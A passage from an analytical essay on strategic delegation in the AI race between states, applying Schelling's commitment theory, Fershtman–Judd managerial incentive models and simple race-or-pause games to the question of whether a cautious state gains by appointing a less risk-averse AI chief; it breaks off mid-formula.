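# Strategic delegation in AI rivalry: appointing leaders or firms less averse to catastrophe risk

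## Delegation as a form of commitment

Strategic delegation means choosing a decision-maker whose aims differ from one's own in order to influence how rivals act. In the rivalry between states over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), it raises the counterintuitive question of whether a state that fears an AI catastrophe could gain by putting someone less fearful in charge.

Delegation could work as a commitment by changing what a rival expects. A rival that expects a cautious state to slow down can press ahead and count on winning. If the cautious state hands its AI programme to an official or company that plainly worries less about disaster, the rival must expect a race whatever it does, and may decide that holding back is safer. The cautious state would then have the lead without a full race. It is far from obvious that events would go that way. Theorists have studied delegates in bargaining,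 business and war for decades, and others have modelled AI races, but no published paper seems to combine the two, so applying the work on delegation to AI races is an inference.

### A buyer who cannot pay more

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer merely announces that $16,000 is the limit, a seller who knows the true value can wait for a better offer. Now suppose that the buyer is an agent for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, and that the seller knows this. The seller can then only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

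In this example the board is the principal, the party whose interests are at stake and who chooses the decision-maker. The agent is the delegate, who makes the decision for the principal. The price limit is a commitment, a step that limits one's own later choices and so changes what others expect. The seller's best reply is the action that serves the seller best, given what the other side will do. The seller does best to hold out against a buyer who can still raise the offer, but to sell to an agent who cannot, as long as the seller prefers $16,000 to keeping the house.

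The board does better by having less freedom, which is the central paradox of Schelling's essay. An agent can produce this effect through instructions that are hard to change, as with the board, or through the agent's own incentives. Schelling observed that a motorist settling a claim out of court cannot threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company, which has a reputation to keep up for the next accident. Temperament can have the same effect. A clever negotiator may struggle to look as obstinate as a person who really is obstinate, which is a reason to hire the obstinate one. An AI official who fears catastrophe less than the state does would be this sort of delegate and would need no orders to press on.

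Schelling also described how such commitments can fail. The buyer might instead make a legally binding bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. But the seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Appointing an agent can fail in the same way if the seller can contact the board directly. The seller may also have committed to accept no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale and both sides lose a deal they wanted.

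### Choosing the agent for their motives

Schelling (1980) took the idea further in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He counted as commitment any manoeuvre that irrevocably transfers the final decision to another party who will have a motive to carry it out. For example, a firm that uses a debt-collection agency no longer has to hear its debtors plead. A government that visibly puts "a military commander of known motivation" in charge makes others believe in a response from which the government itself might shrink once its threat had failed. He interpreted the American defence agreement with the Nationalist government of China partly as a way to shift the decision to someone whose resolve was less in doubt. Advocates of giving nuclear weapons to European governments openly argued that those governments might seem more resolute than the United States in some contingencies.

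He went further in a parenthesis, writing that it can be rational for a player to destroy their own rationality and that "it may also be rational for a player to select irrational partners or agents."

A small game in the same passage shows the mechanism precisely. Column moves first, choosing I or II, and Row then replies with i or ii. A third party, the agent, has no power at the start but stands to receive a by-product of the outcome.

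| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Reply i | Row 5, Column 3, agent 2 | Row 0, Column 2, agent 1 |
| Reply ii | Row 0, Column 4, agent 1 | Row 1, Column 5, agent 0 |

If Row makes the reply, Row will answer I with i and II with ii. Column foresees this and chooses II, which gives Column 5 and Row 1. Suppose instead that Row irreversibly hands the reply to the agent, who does better with i in both columns. Column now gets 3 from I and 2 from II, so Column chooses I, which gives Row 5. After paying the agent 2, Row keeps 3, which is more than the 1 Row gets without delegating.

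This agent is rational, and matters because it would answer II with i. Row would never make that reply in person, since it leaves Row with 0 when 1 was available. The agent never has to make it either, as long as Column understands that the agent is in charge. If Column plays II by mistake, Row gets 0, or minus 1 after paying the agent. Schelling allowed for such errors, noting that anyone who commits to a threat has to count the chance that the other side will not heed it. In an AI rivalry, an unheeded threat means that two powers race, one of them against its own better judgement.

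This book strongly influenced later theorists. Myerson recalls in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out how much the ability to make firm commitments matters in strategy.

### The AI race in outline

In the basic picture of the AI race, two powers, usually the United States and China, compete for a prize that goes to whoever arrives first. A catastrophe would hit both, and safety work slows down whoever does it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a very simple model of this race. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to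 reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a large payoff and the other a smaller one. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

Suppose the winner receives 10 and the loser 2, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace has a one-in-four chance of beating an accelerating rival. If both countries keep to the baseline pace, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 8, minus the shared cost. If that cost is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is above 2, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, so restraint still requires each country to believe that the other will hold back.

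*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a state that either pauses for maximum safety or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Its choice depends on how the harm from losing control compares with the value of a safe win. The harm can exceed that value, as it would if civilisation were lost. Roussel and colleagues also stress that states act on the harm as they perceive it. Although they do not make the connection, delegation could therefore change a state's choice, because the decision would rest on the delegate's perception of the harm.

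In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the simple kind they study (an equilibrium is a pattern of play from which neither firm gains by departing alone). When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can pace themselves. In between, either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also fit competition between the United States and China. It bears on a current dispute over whether to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing capabilities so that safety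 research could catch up, and one obstacle is the fear that a rival will press ahead if anyone slows.

### Other reasons to delegate

Most delegation has nothing to do with rivals. The classic argument for it, for which *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) cites Aghion and Tirole (1997) and Dessein (2002), rests on the agent's better information. A government might let an engineer decide whether an AI system is ready for release because the engineer can interpret test results that the minister cannot. The government, as principal, wants an engineer who shares its aims, but accepts some difference in aims to get the engineer's knowledge. In strategic delegation, the principal wants a delegate whose aims differ from its own, because a rival dealing with the principal directly would act in ways the principal wants to prevent.

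The same 2023 paper illustrates the contrast. A principal must make a decision based on news that an agent with a stake in the outcome may manipulate, and can delegate the decision to an intermediary who values the safe option differently. Even if the intermediary knows no more than the principal, delegation changes the agent's behavior because the agent now has to persuade the intermediary.

Appointments made for domestic reasons are hard to tell apart from strategic ones. A president may give the AI brief to an accelerationist, someone who favours developing AI as fast as possible with few restraints, to please donors or hold a coalition together. Or the president may simply agree with the accelerationist, and so was never the cautious principal that the argument requires. One test is whether the principal would make the same appointment if no rival could ever learn of it. If so, the motive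 is not strategic. The appointment may still change what the rival does, since the rival has to deal with the appointee whatever the motive. Outsiders can rarely apply the test with confidence. Schelling admitted that, with commitment tactics in general, an observer can seldom tell a calculated use from an intuitive or accidental one.

### What the argument needs

For a cautious state to gain from a less cautious delegate, four things have to be true together:

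- The delegate really would act differently from the principal.
- The rival knows this.
- The mandate lasts.
- The rival's best reply to a more determined opponent is to give way.

A delegate may give catastrophe less weight than the principal does because the delegate is more willing to gamble, thinks disaster less likely, or expects it to do less harm. These differences matter only if they change a decision, and Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to doubt that they would. In Tan's model of a race already under way, a catastrophe harms winner and loser alike, so that harm appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying first and waiting, and cancels out. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect when anyone deploys. If that is right, a fearful leader and a fearless one would deploy at the same moment, and replacing one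 with the other would give the rival no new information. The result depends on the winner taking almost the whole prize and on each side assuming that its rival will accelerate. Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before the race has begun, find that the size of the harm does affect the decision.

A change of policy works as a commitment only if the rival knows about it. Schelling wrote that the house buyer's tactic needlessly gives up flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it. When two sides bargain by mail, a letter that binds its writer once signed does no good until it arrives, and by then the other side may have signed one of its own. A state that secretly told its AI chief to race would take on the dangers of racing without getting its rival to hold back.

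The mandate means the powers and goals that the principal gives the delegate, including how hard they are to withdraw. Row's move in the table works only because Row cannot take it back. A head of government who can dismiss the AI chief at any time still controls the decision. The head of government will be most tempted to take it back when the rival has refused to yield and the delegate is about to do what the principal dreads. A rival that expects this will ignore the appointment.

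The AI models support the argument least on the question of how the rival would reply. In the invented figures, if one country has already accelerated, the other expects 4 by keeping to the baseline pace and 6 by accelerating, in each case minus the shared cost. It therefore accelerates, however large that cost is, because the danger already exists and restraint would not remove it. For delegation to work, the rivalry must be closer to a game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. Abraham and colleagues judge the conditions for such a game generally unrealistic for AGI. On their account, a visibly reckless delegate would provoke the race that the principal feared, and could also end mutual restraint that was stable before the appointment.

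Their result depends on the assumption that a single accelerating country is enough to create the full danger. They mention, as a possible extension, a version in which two racers are more dangerous than one, which would give a frightened rival some reason to hold back. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state pauses even though its opponent races on if the cost of catastrophe is high enough. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when one side's best reply to more from the other is to do less, and strategic complements when it is to do more. Which kind of delegate is worth having depends on which case applies. Fershtman and Judd (1987) found in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* that owners pay managers to be more aggressive than profit alone would justify when firms compete on quantity, and less aggressive when firms compete on price.

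## The Fershtman–Judd model of hired managers

Economists usually assume that a firm's owner wants as much profit as possible. Fershtman and Judd showed why such an owner may do better to hire a manager with a different goal when the firm has only a few competitors, who adjust to what its manager does. A manager who overlooks part of a firm's costs resembles an official who overlooks part of the danger of advanced AI.

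John Vickers, in 1985, and Sklivas, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987), also reached the idea at about the same time. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, traces all three papers back to Schelling.

### Paying a manager to overlook costs

In the model, two firms make the same product. Each owner publicly sets the terms of a manager's pay. The managers then simultaneously choose how much to produce. The owners want profit and the managers want pay.

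Each manager's pay rises with a mixture of profit and sales, where sales means the money that customers pay before the firm subtracts its costs. The owner chooses a weight, a, and the manager maximises

a × profit + (1 − a) × sales.

Because profit equals sales minus costs, this is the same as

sales − a × costs.

A manager with a weight of 1 maximises profit, as the owner would, so delegation is strategic only if the owner chooses a different weight. A manager with a weight of 0.25 counts only a quarter of the firm's costs. That manager produces as much as a profit-maximising manager would if each unit cost a quarter as much to make, though the firm still pays the full cost.

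Suppose that the price in dollars is 80 minus the two firms' total output, and that each unit costs $20 to make. If firm 2 produces q₂ units, the manager of firm 1 does best to produce

q₁ = (80 − 20a₁ − q₂) / 2.

A lower weight a₁ therefore raises firm 1's output for any given output of firm 2. The same formula with the firms swapped shows that firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit firm 1 makes, because the extra unit lowers the price and firm 2 gains less from its last few sales.

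If both weights are 1, each firm makes 20 units, the price is $40 and each firm earns $400. If the owner of firm 1 instead chooses a weight of 0.25 while firm 2 still maximises profit, firm 1's manager acts as if units cost $5 and makes 30 of them. Firm 2 makes 15. The price falls to $35, so firm 1 earns $450 and firm 2 earns $225.

Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 cuts back. If firm 2 had gone on making 20 units, the price would have dropped to $30 and firm 1 would have earned only $300. Firm 2 cuts back because 15 units is its most profitable reply to firm 1's 30, not out of fear. An owner who hired such a manager in secret would lose money, because firm 2 would have no reason to cut back.

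The owner of firm 1 would also like to go back on the arrangement once it has worked. With firm 2 settled on 15 units, firm 1 would earn the most, about $506, by producing 22.5 units. But if firm 2's manager expected the owner to step in and order that output, firm 2 would produce more than 15. A government with a bold AI chief could likewise want to overrule the chief and ease off once the rival had slowed down.

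### When both owners delegate

A weight of 0.25 is the best choice for the owner of firm 1 only if the other owner does nothing. As Ritz points out, a lone delegator is like a Stackelberg leader, a firm that fixes its output first and leaves the other to adjust. But the owner of firm 2 can hire the same kind of manager. The best response to 0.25 is a weight of about 0.44, which raises firm 2's profit from $225 to about $253 and cuts firm 1's from $450 to about $295. The owner of firm 1 would then want a new weight. Neither owner gains by changing weights when both are 0.4. Each manager then acts as if units cost $8, each firm makes 24 units, the price is $32 and each firm earns $288.

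The table shows the firms' profits if the owners can choose only a weight of 1 or 0.4. Firm 1's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Firm 2 uses 1 | Firm 2 uses 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses 1 | $400, $400 | $256, $448 |
| Firm 1 uses 0.4 | $448, $256 | $288, $288 |

If the rival uses 0.4, an owner earns $288 by also using 0.4 and $256 by not delegating. If the rival does not delegate, the owner earns $448 by delegating and $400 by not delegating. Each owner therefore delegates regardless of what the other does, and each earns $112 less than if neither had. Ritz calls this outcome a prisoners' dilemma. The firms were already competing, and the chance to choose managers strategically makes that competition more damaging to both.

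Customers benefit, since the price falls from $40 to $32. Sklivas likewise found that firms competing on quantity behave more like firms in a perfectly competitive market, where the price falls to the cost of production, than they would with profit-maximising managers. Society might therefore welcome strategic delegation in an ordinary market, but it would have much less reason to do so in an AI race if the two sides were producing more danger for everyone else.

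Owners distort their managers' incentives more when there is more money to win. When both owners delegate, each lowers the cost that the manager perceives by a fifth of the gap between the highest price any customer would pay, here $80, and the true unit cost of $20. A fifth of that $60 gap is $12, so the manager acts as if units cost $8. If the highest price were $110, the perceived cost would fall to $2. If AI rivalry worked the same way, a more valuable prize would lead both states to choose more reckless delegates, and both would be worse off as a result.

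Fershtman and Judd also let costs be uncertain when the owners write the contracts. Owners then depart less from pure profit incentives, though they depart more if the two firms' costs tend to rise and fall together. The smaller departure is probably because a manager who counts only part of the costs also responds to only part of any change in them, and so cuts output too little if costs turn out far higher than expected.

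An official who discounts the danger of AI would likewise respond too little to a serious warning sign. Since nobody knows how large the danger is, a cautious state has a reason to choose a delegate only slightly bolder than itself, even where delegation helps it. The second result favors a bolder delegate. AI that is hard to control in one country will probably be hard to control in another, so the dangers facing two rivals are likely to rise and fall together.

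There is some evidence that owners do give managers such incentives. Ritz examined the reports in which large American companies explain executive pay to their shareholders. General Motors' pay committee tied 2003 bonuses to market share as well as net income, and described the targets as very aggressive. Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch also took market share into account. In June 2005 General Motors' discounts averaged $7,032 a vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota. Ritz argues that managers' incentives help explain why such discounts squeezed profits across the American car industry.

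Ritz admits that this evidence is selective. A board might also reward market share without considering how competitors will react, for example because it is easy to measure.

In Ritz's own model, rewarding a manager for market share makes the manager more aggressive, but it also serves a second purpose by making the manager harder for a rival to push into retreat. If both owners use market-share contracts, they still face a prisoners' dilemma, but they lose less than with contracts based on sales. A state choosing an AI chief might similarly care more about whether the person would give way to foreign pressure than about how fast they want to go.

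### Gentler managers when firms compete on price

The result reverses if the firms set prices and their products differ, so the firm with the higher price loses only some of its customers. In an invented example, each firm sells 20 units when prices are equal, and the higher-priced firm loses one sale to its rival for every dollar of difference. Each unit again costs $20 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each charges $40 and each firm earns $400, as before.

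If an owner now hired an aggressive manager, that manager would cut the price, the other firm would cut its own in reply, and both firms would earn less. The owner does better with a weight on profit above 1, which penalises sales. If the owner of firm 1 chooses a weight of 1.75, the manager acts as if each unit cost $35 and charges $50. The other manager, who still maximises profit, no longer faces a competitor charging $40 and raises the price to $45. Firm 1 sells 15 units and makes $30 on each, so its profit rises to $450. Firm 2 earns $625.

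If both owners delegate, they settle on a weight of 2. Each firm then charges $60, still sells 20 units, and earns $800. The gain is this large only because customers in the example buy 40 units in total at any price, whereas in most markets high prices would drive some of them away. But the direction of the change agrees with what Fershtman and Judd found for price competition. Sklivas described the resulting behaviour as closer to collusion, although the owners never have to agree on anything. Each owner gains from having a gentle manager, even though the rival gains more.

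In AI, the counterpart would be a state that gains by putting someone more cautious than itself in charge, because its rival then feels able to slow down too.

### Strategic substitutes and complements

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) named the two cases in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1985. They asked how a more aggressive move by one firm, meaning a larger output or a lower price, affects the other firm's marginal profit, which is what that firm would gain from being slightly more aggressive itself. Marginal profit falls when the firms' actions are strategic substitutes and rises when they are strategic complements.

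In the quantity example, firm 2 gains roughly 60 − 2q₂ − q₁ dollars from making one more unit. Each unit that firm 1 adds reduces that gain by a dollar, so outputs are substitutes. In the price example, firm 2 gains roughly 40 − 2p₂ + p₁ dollars from raising its price by a dollar, where p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices. Each dollar that firm 1 cuts from its price reduces that gain by a dollar, which makes a price cut more attractive to firm 2, so prices are complements.

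The same distinction matters to governments that want to help their exporters. Hamilton, Bontems and Lepore (2013) note in *Oligopoly Intermediation, Relative Rivalry, and the Mode of Competition* that a subsidy is best when firms' actions are substitutes, and a tax when they are complements.

Bulow and colleagues warned that a rival may respond to aggression by backing off or by becoming more aggressive itself, whether firms compete on quantity or price. Outputs can be strategic complements, for instance, if a given percentage rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage. Owners therefore can't always assume that quantity competition calls for aggressive managers and price competition for gentle ones.

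Hamilton and colleagues modelled two firms that buy an input in one market and sell a finished product in another. They found that prices are strategic complements when the firms compete about equally hard in both markets, but can become strategic substitutes when competition is much fiercer in one market than in the other.

Calling AI competition a "race" therefore does not establish which case applies. Two powers might compete in several ways at once, and a rival may respond differently to each. If one side buys up scarce chips and drives up their price, the other may buy fewer, but if one side shortens its safety tests, the other may feel it has to do the same. A bold delegate in charge of both chips and testing could then help the state in one area and hurt it in the other.

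The difference between price and quantity competition also shrinks when owners have more control over their managers. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, Miller and Pazgal (2001) let owners base a manager's pay on the rival firm's profit as well as their own firm's. Owners competing on price make the manager care a little about the rival's profit, while owners competing on quantity make the manager want to reduce it. The final prices and outputs are then the same under both kinds of competition.

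In their simplest example, production costs nothing and a firm's sales fall by one unit when it raises its price by one. If sales also rise by half a unit when the rival raises its price by one, the owners choose a weight on the rival's profit of plus one-third under price competition and minus one-fifth under quantity competition. The price is 0.75 in both cases, whereas without strategic contracts it would be about 0.67 under price competition and 0.80 under quantity competition.

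Neither of these managers overlooks costs. A manager with a negative weight on the rival's profit is willing to give up some profit to hurt the rival. Such a manager is closer to a nationalist official who wants the other country to lose than to an accelerationist who plays down the danger. The two officials might look equally aggressive from abroad, but if the rival offered a deal that was good for both sides, the accelerationist might accept it, while the nationalist would object to the rival's gain.

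### Hiring managers for their beliefs

A head of government can rarely pay an AI chief by formula and usually picks someone whose views are already known. Later economists studied this kind of choice with models in which owners hire managers with mistaken beliefs.

Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, found that owners hire aggressive managers whether the firms compete on price or on quantity. They noted that this contrasts with earlier work on delegation. Such a result can arise when a bias affects more than one decision. A manager who overestimates how much research spending raises sales will spend more on research. A rival may respond by spending less, even if it would have matched a price cut. An aggressive manager can then raise the owner's profit in a market where a gentle one would be best under the simple rule.

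*CEO Bias and Product Substitutability in Oligopoly Games* (Schroeder, Tremblay and Tremblay, 2022) considers managers who misjudge how closely two firms' products compete. In its model, owners want a manager who underestimates this, whether the firms compete on quantity or on price. Suppose an extra unit of the rival's output lowers a firm's price half as much as an extra unit of its own. Under quantity competition, each owner then wants a manager who believes the rival's effect is four-fifths of its true size.

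A manager who sees the rival as a distant competitor acts more aggressively when the firms compete on quantity, by producing more. Both owners hire this kind of manager, and both earn less than they would have with unbiased managers. When the firms compete on price, the same belief makes the manager less aggressive. The manager charges more, and both firms earn more. An owner therefore has to know how the firms compete to predict what the manager will do.

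Schroeder and colleagues cannot say in general which kind of bias an owner should want if the manager's bias directly changes the rival's best reply to any given output or price. Their results hold when the rival responds only to what the manager does. A reckless AI chief could easily have such a direct effect. Before the chief made any decisions, the appointment might convince the rival's leaders that an accident is likely, or strengthen the hawks in the rival's government.

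Of these models, the one in Englmaier's *Commitment in R&D tournaments via strategic delegation to overoptimistic managers* (2010) is closest to an AI race. In a research tournament, firms spend money to win a prize, and much of what each one spends only cancels out what the others spend. Englmaier found that a firm gains by hiring an overoptimistic manager, and that every firm does so in the only symmetric equilibrium. How optimistic the managers should be depends on how risky the tournament is. Unlike in the quantity example, the firms benefit when all of them delegate, because this lets them avoid spending that only cancels out. Englmaier also modeled firms that invest in cutting their costs before competing on quantity, and again found that owners want overoptimistic managers. In both cases, Englmaier argued that the manager's character can take the place of a contract.

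Optimistic leaders would not necessarily calm an AI race, because the effect depends on what they are optimistic about. A leader who is sure of winning may see little need to hurry, but one who is sure that nothing will go wrong has little reason to slow down. Accelerationists may hold both beliefs, so a rival trying to predict their behavior would need to know which is stronger.

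## Appointing a reckless delegate when the choice is to race or pause

In the Fershtman–Judd model, owners could get slightly more output by making a manager slightly bolder. In much of the debate about AI, a state can only race or pause, although in practice it could choose a speed in between. With only two options, a delegate slightly bolder than the principal will often make the same choice the principal would, so the appointment changes nothing.

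A state can appoint a delegate bold enough to race whatever the rival does. If the rival knows this and the state cannot take the decision back, the appointment can help the state, hurt it or make no difference, as three simple games show. The payoffs are invented, the state's comes first in each cell, and both sides choose at the same time.

### A rival that gives way

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
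|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| State races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is the game of chicken, in which both sides do worst if both race. It is stable for either side to race while the other pauses, but the payoffs don't determine which side will race.

Now the state appoints an official who values a mutual race at 3 instead of 1. The official prefers to race whether the rival pauses (4 versus 3) or races (3 versus 2). The rival therefore gets 2 by pausing or 1 by racing, so it pauses, and the state gets 4.

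The state needs an official who discounts the extra danger that a second racer adds. An official who thought every race less dangerous than the state does, by the same amount whoever took part, would still back down. A mutual race would look better to this official, but pausing while the rival raced would look better by the same amount, because the rival's race endangers both countries. The rival would then have no reason to back down.

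The rival can appoint the same kind of official, and then both sides race and get 1 each. In the quantity example, each owner gained by delegating whatever the other did. Here, a state whose rival has already appointed a reckless official gets 1 if it does the same and 2 if it doesn't, so the outcome depends on who appoints first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says more generally that being able to commit usually helps the party that does so, but that incompatible commitments can lead to a "commitment race" or to conflict.

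Being able to appoint a reckless delegate can hurt both sides if they decide on appointments at the same time. Without delegates, if neither side has reason to expect the other to yield, each races half the time in the symmetric equilibrium. Each side's average payoff is 2.5, and both race 25 per cent of the time. With delegates, each side appoints one 60 per cent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. The average payoff falls to 2.2, and the chance that both race rises to 40 per cent.

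A reckless delegate can deter a rival only if the rival prefers defeat to a more dangerous race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test. But it also describes a kind of state that would not give way, because it cares above all about survival and regards being at an adversary's mercy as no better than extinction. If such a state saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that its adversary would build one otherwise, it would build, despite the danger to everyone. A reckless official on the other side would only make it more certain that it had to race.

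### Restraint that depends on trust

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this trust game, called a stag hunt, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as they were in the first section when the shared cost was high.

Suppose the state appoints an official who values racing against a pausing rival at 5 instead of 3. The official then prefers to race whatever the rival does. The rival would get 1 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it races too, and each side gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get from a mutual pause. If both sides were already racing, the appointment has no immediate effect, but it removes the chance of returning to a mutual pause.

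A milder appointment can also do damage. The state would pause if it thought the rival at least 50 per cent likely to pause. An official who rates every outcome that involves a race half a point higher than the state does would still prefer a mutual pause, but would pause only if they thought the rival at least two-thirds likely to do so. A rival that knows this has less reason to expect the state to pause, and may race as a precaution.

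### Racing that needs no encouragement

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This pre-emption game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides race and each gets a payoff of 2. The state would race even without a reckless official, and its rival already expects this, so only a more cautious delegate could change anything.

### Four worlds in one model

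The three games come from three sets of invented numbers. Roussel and colleagues derive their games from a single model, which makes it possible to see what moves two states from one game to another. Their states are deciding whether to race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. One state, the front-runner, starts ahead of the other, the laggard. The model has five variables:

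- Δ is the front-runner's lead in things such as computing power and research. It is 0 if the states are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- C is the harm to each state if the winner loses control of its ASI, measured against the value of a safe win.
- σ stands for technological uncertainty. When it is low, the state that is ahead is more certain to win.
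- s is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which gives a winning racer its 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

The 15 per cent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. Among more than 2,700 of them, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes this bad.

A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner's odds of winning are e^(Δ/σ) to 1. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its own odds by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. This factor is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

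Each state has two thresholds. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state pauses against a pausing rival if C is at least

W(1 − e^(−B))Q / (1 − s) − 1,

and it pauses against a racing rival if C is at least

sW(e^B − 1)Q / (1 − s) − 1.

If the states are level, the winner takes everything, and σ is 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds each state does whatever it expects the other to do (Trust), and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). In the fourth world, Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

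Roussel and colleagues assume that both states have the same C and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. The last column of the table therefore extends their model to a delegate who always races.

| World | What the states do | Matching game | Effect of a delegate who always races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Pre-emption game | None |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Trust game | Ends a mutual pause |
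| Safe Harmony | Both pause | None of the three | Adds danger and wins no concession |
| Subversion | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | None of the three | Both race if the front-runner appoints one |

Suppose two level states in the Trust world both put C at 5. Each expects 0.50 if both pause and −0.33 if both race. One appoints an official who puts C at 1, which is below 1.6, so the official races even if the rival pauses. The rival then expects −0.43 if it pauses and −0.33 if it races, so it races too.

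The same official would be harmless if losing the race mattered less. If W were 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold would be about 0.8, and the official, who puts C at 1, would pause as long as the rival did. Raising σ to 0.2 has a similar effect, because a state that races is then less sure of winning.

None of the four worlds is the give-way game, because the thresholds rule it out. When 1 is added to each threshold, the second is s × e^B times the first. Since C cannot be negative, racing against a pausing rival can be worthwhile only if s is greater than e^(−B), which makes s × e^B greater than 1 and the second threshold higher than the first. A state that would race against a pausing rival would therefore also race against a racing one, so no rival in this model backs down because the other side has become reckless.

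This result depends on the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. When the states are level, the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent with one racer and 15 per cent with two, so the second racer adds little danger. It would add more if the loser kept going and could also lose control of its own system. Roussel and colleagues mention a race that continues after the first success as a possible extension.

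### When the front-runner pauses and the laggard races

In the Subversion world, a cautious front-runner seems most in need of a bolder official. Suppose the front-runner has a lead of 0.2, and W is again 1 and σ is 0.1. It would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. It pauses against a racing laggard if C is above about 1.35, and the laggard races against a pausing front-runner if C is below about 3.56. If both states put C at 2, their expected payoffs, with the front-runner's first, are as follows.

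| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Front-runner races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Suppose the front-runner appoints an accelerationist who puts C at 0, meaning that a catastrophe would be no worse than losing the race. Against a racing laggard, this official expects a payoff of 0.75 from racing and 0.62 from pausing, and so races. The laggard keeps racing too, because it would back down only if it put C above about 16. The front-runner's payoff falls from 0.51 to 0.45 by its own reckoning, and the chance of catastrophe rises from about 6 per cent to 15 per cent.

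The same official would pause if the laggard paused, expecting 0.88 from pausing and 0.83 from racing, because a catastrophe would still cost the official the prize and the front-runner will probably win without taking that risk. This matters if the laggard chooses first and the front-runner can respond to its choice. A front-runner without a delegate would pause either way, so the laggard could race and get 0.21. With the accelerationist in charge, the laggard gets −0.20 if it races and 0.12 if it pauses. It therefore pauses, and the front-runner's payoff rises from 0.51 to 0.88.

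The front-runner does best to appoint an official who will race only if the laggard does. Like the agent in Schelling's small game, this official would make a reply that the principal would not. An official who thinks racing is completely safe would race even if the laggard paused, so the laggard would gain nothing by pausing.

The threat works only if the front-runner sees the laggard racing in time. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks away can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In their model, a front-runner can pause without necessarily losing. In one equilibrium, the front-runner waits while the other firm races to catch up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety allows. An accelerationist who refused to wait would prevent the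 two firms from reaching that point.

### Which game is the AI race?

Researchers disagree about which game best describes the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as the state's own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety falls behind if the other keeps going. The formula leaves out catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and loss of control a more distant one. Every state in this model already behaves like an accelerationist, so appointing an accelerationist delegate would change nothing.

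RAND has published two models that allow for more than one outcome. One of them, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

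In the other RAND model, by Abraham and colleagues, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

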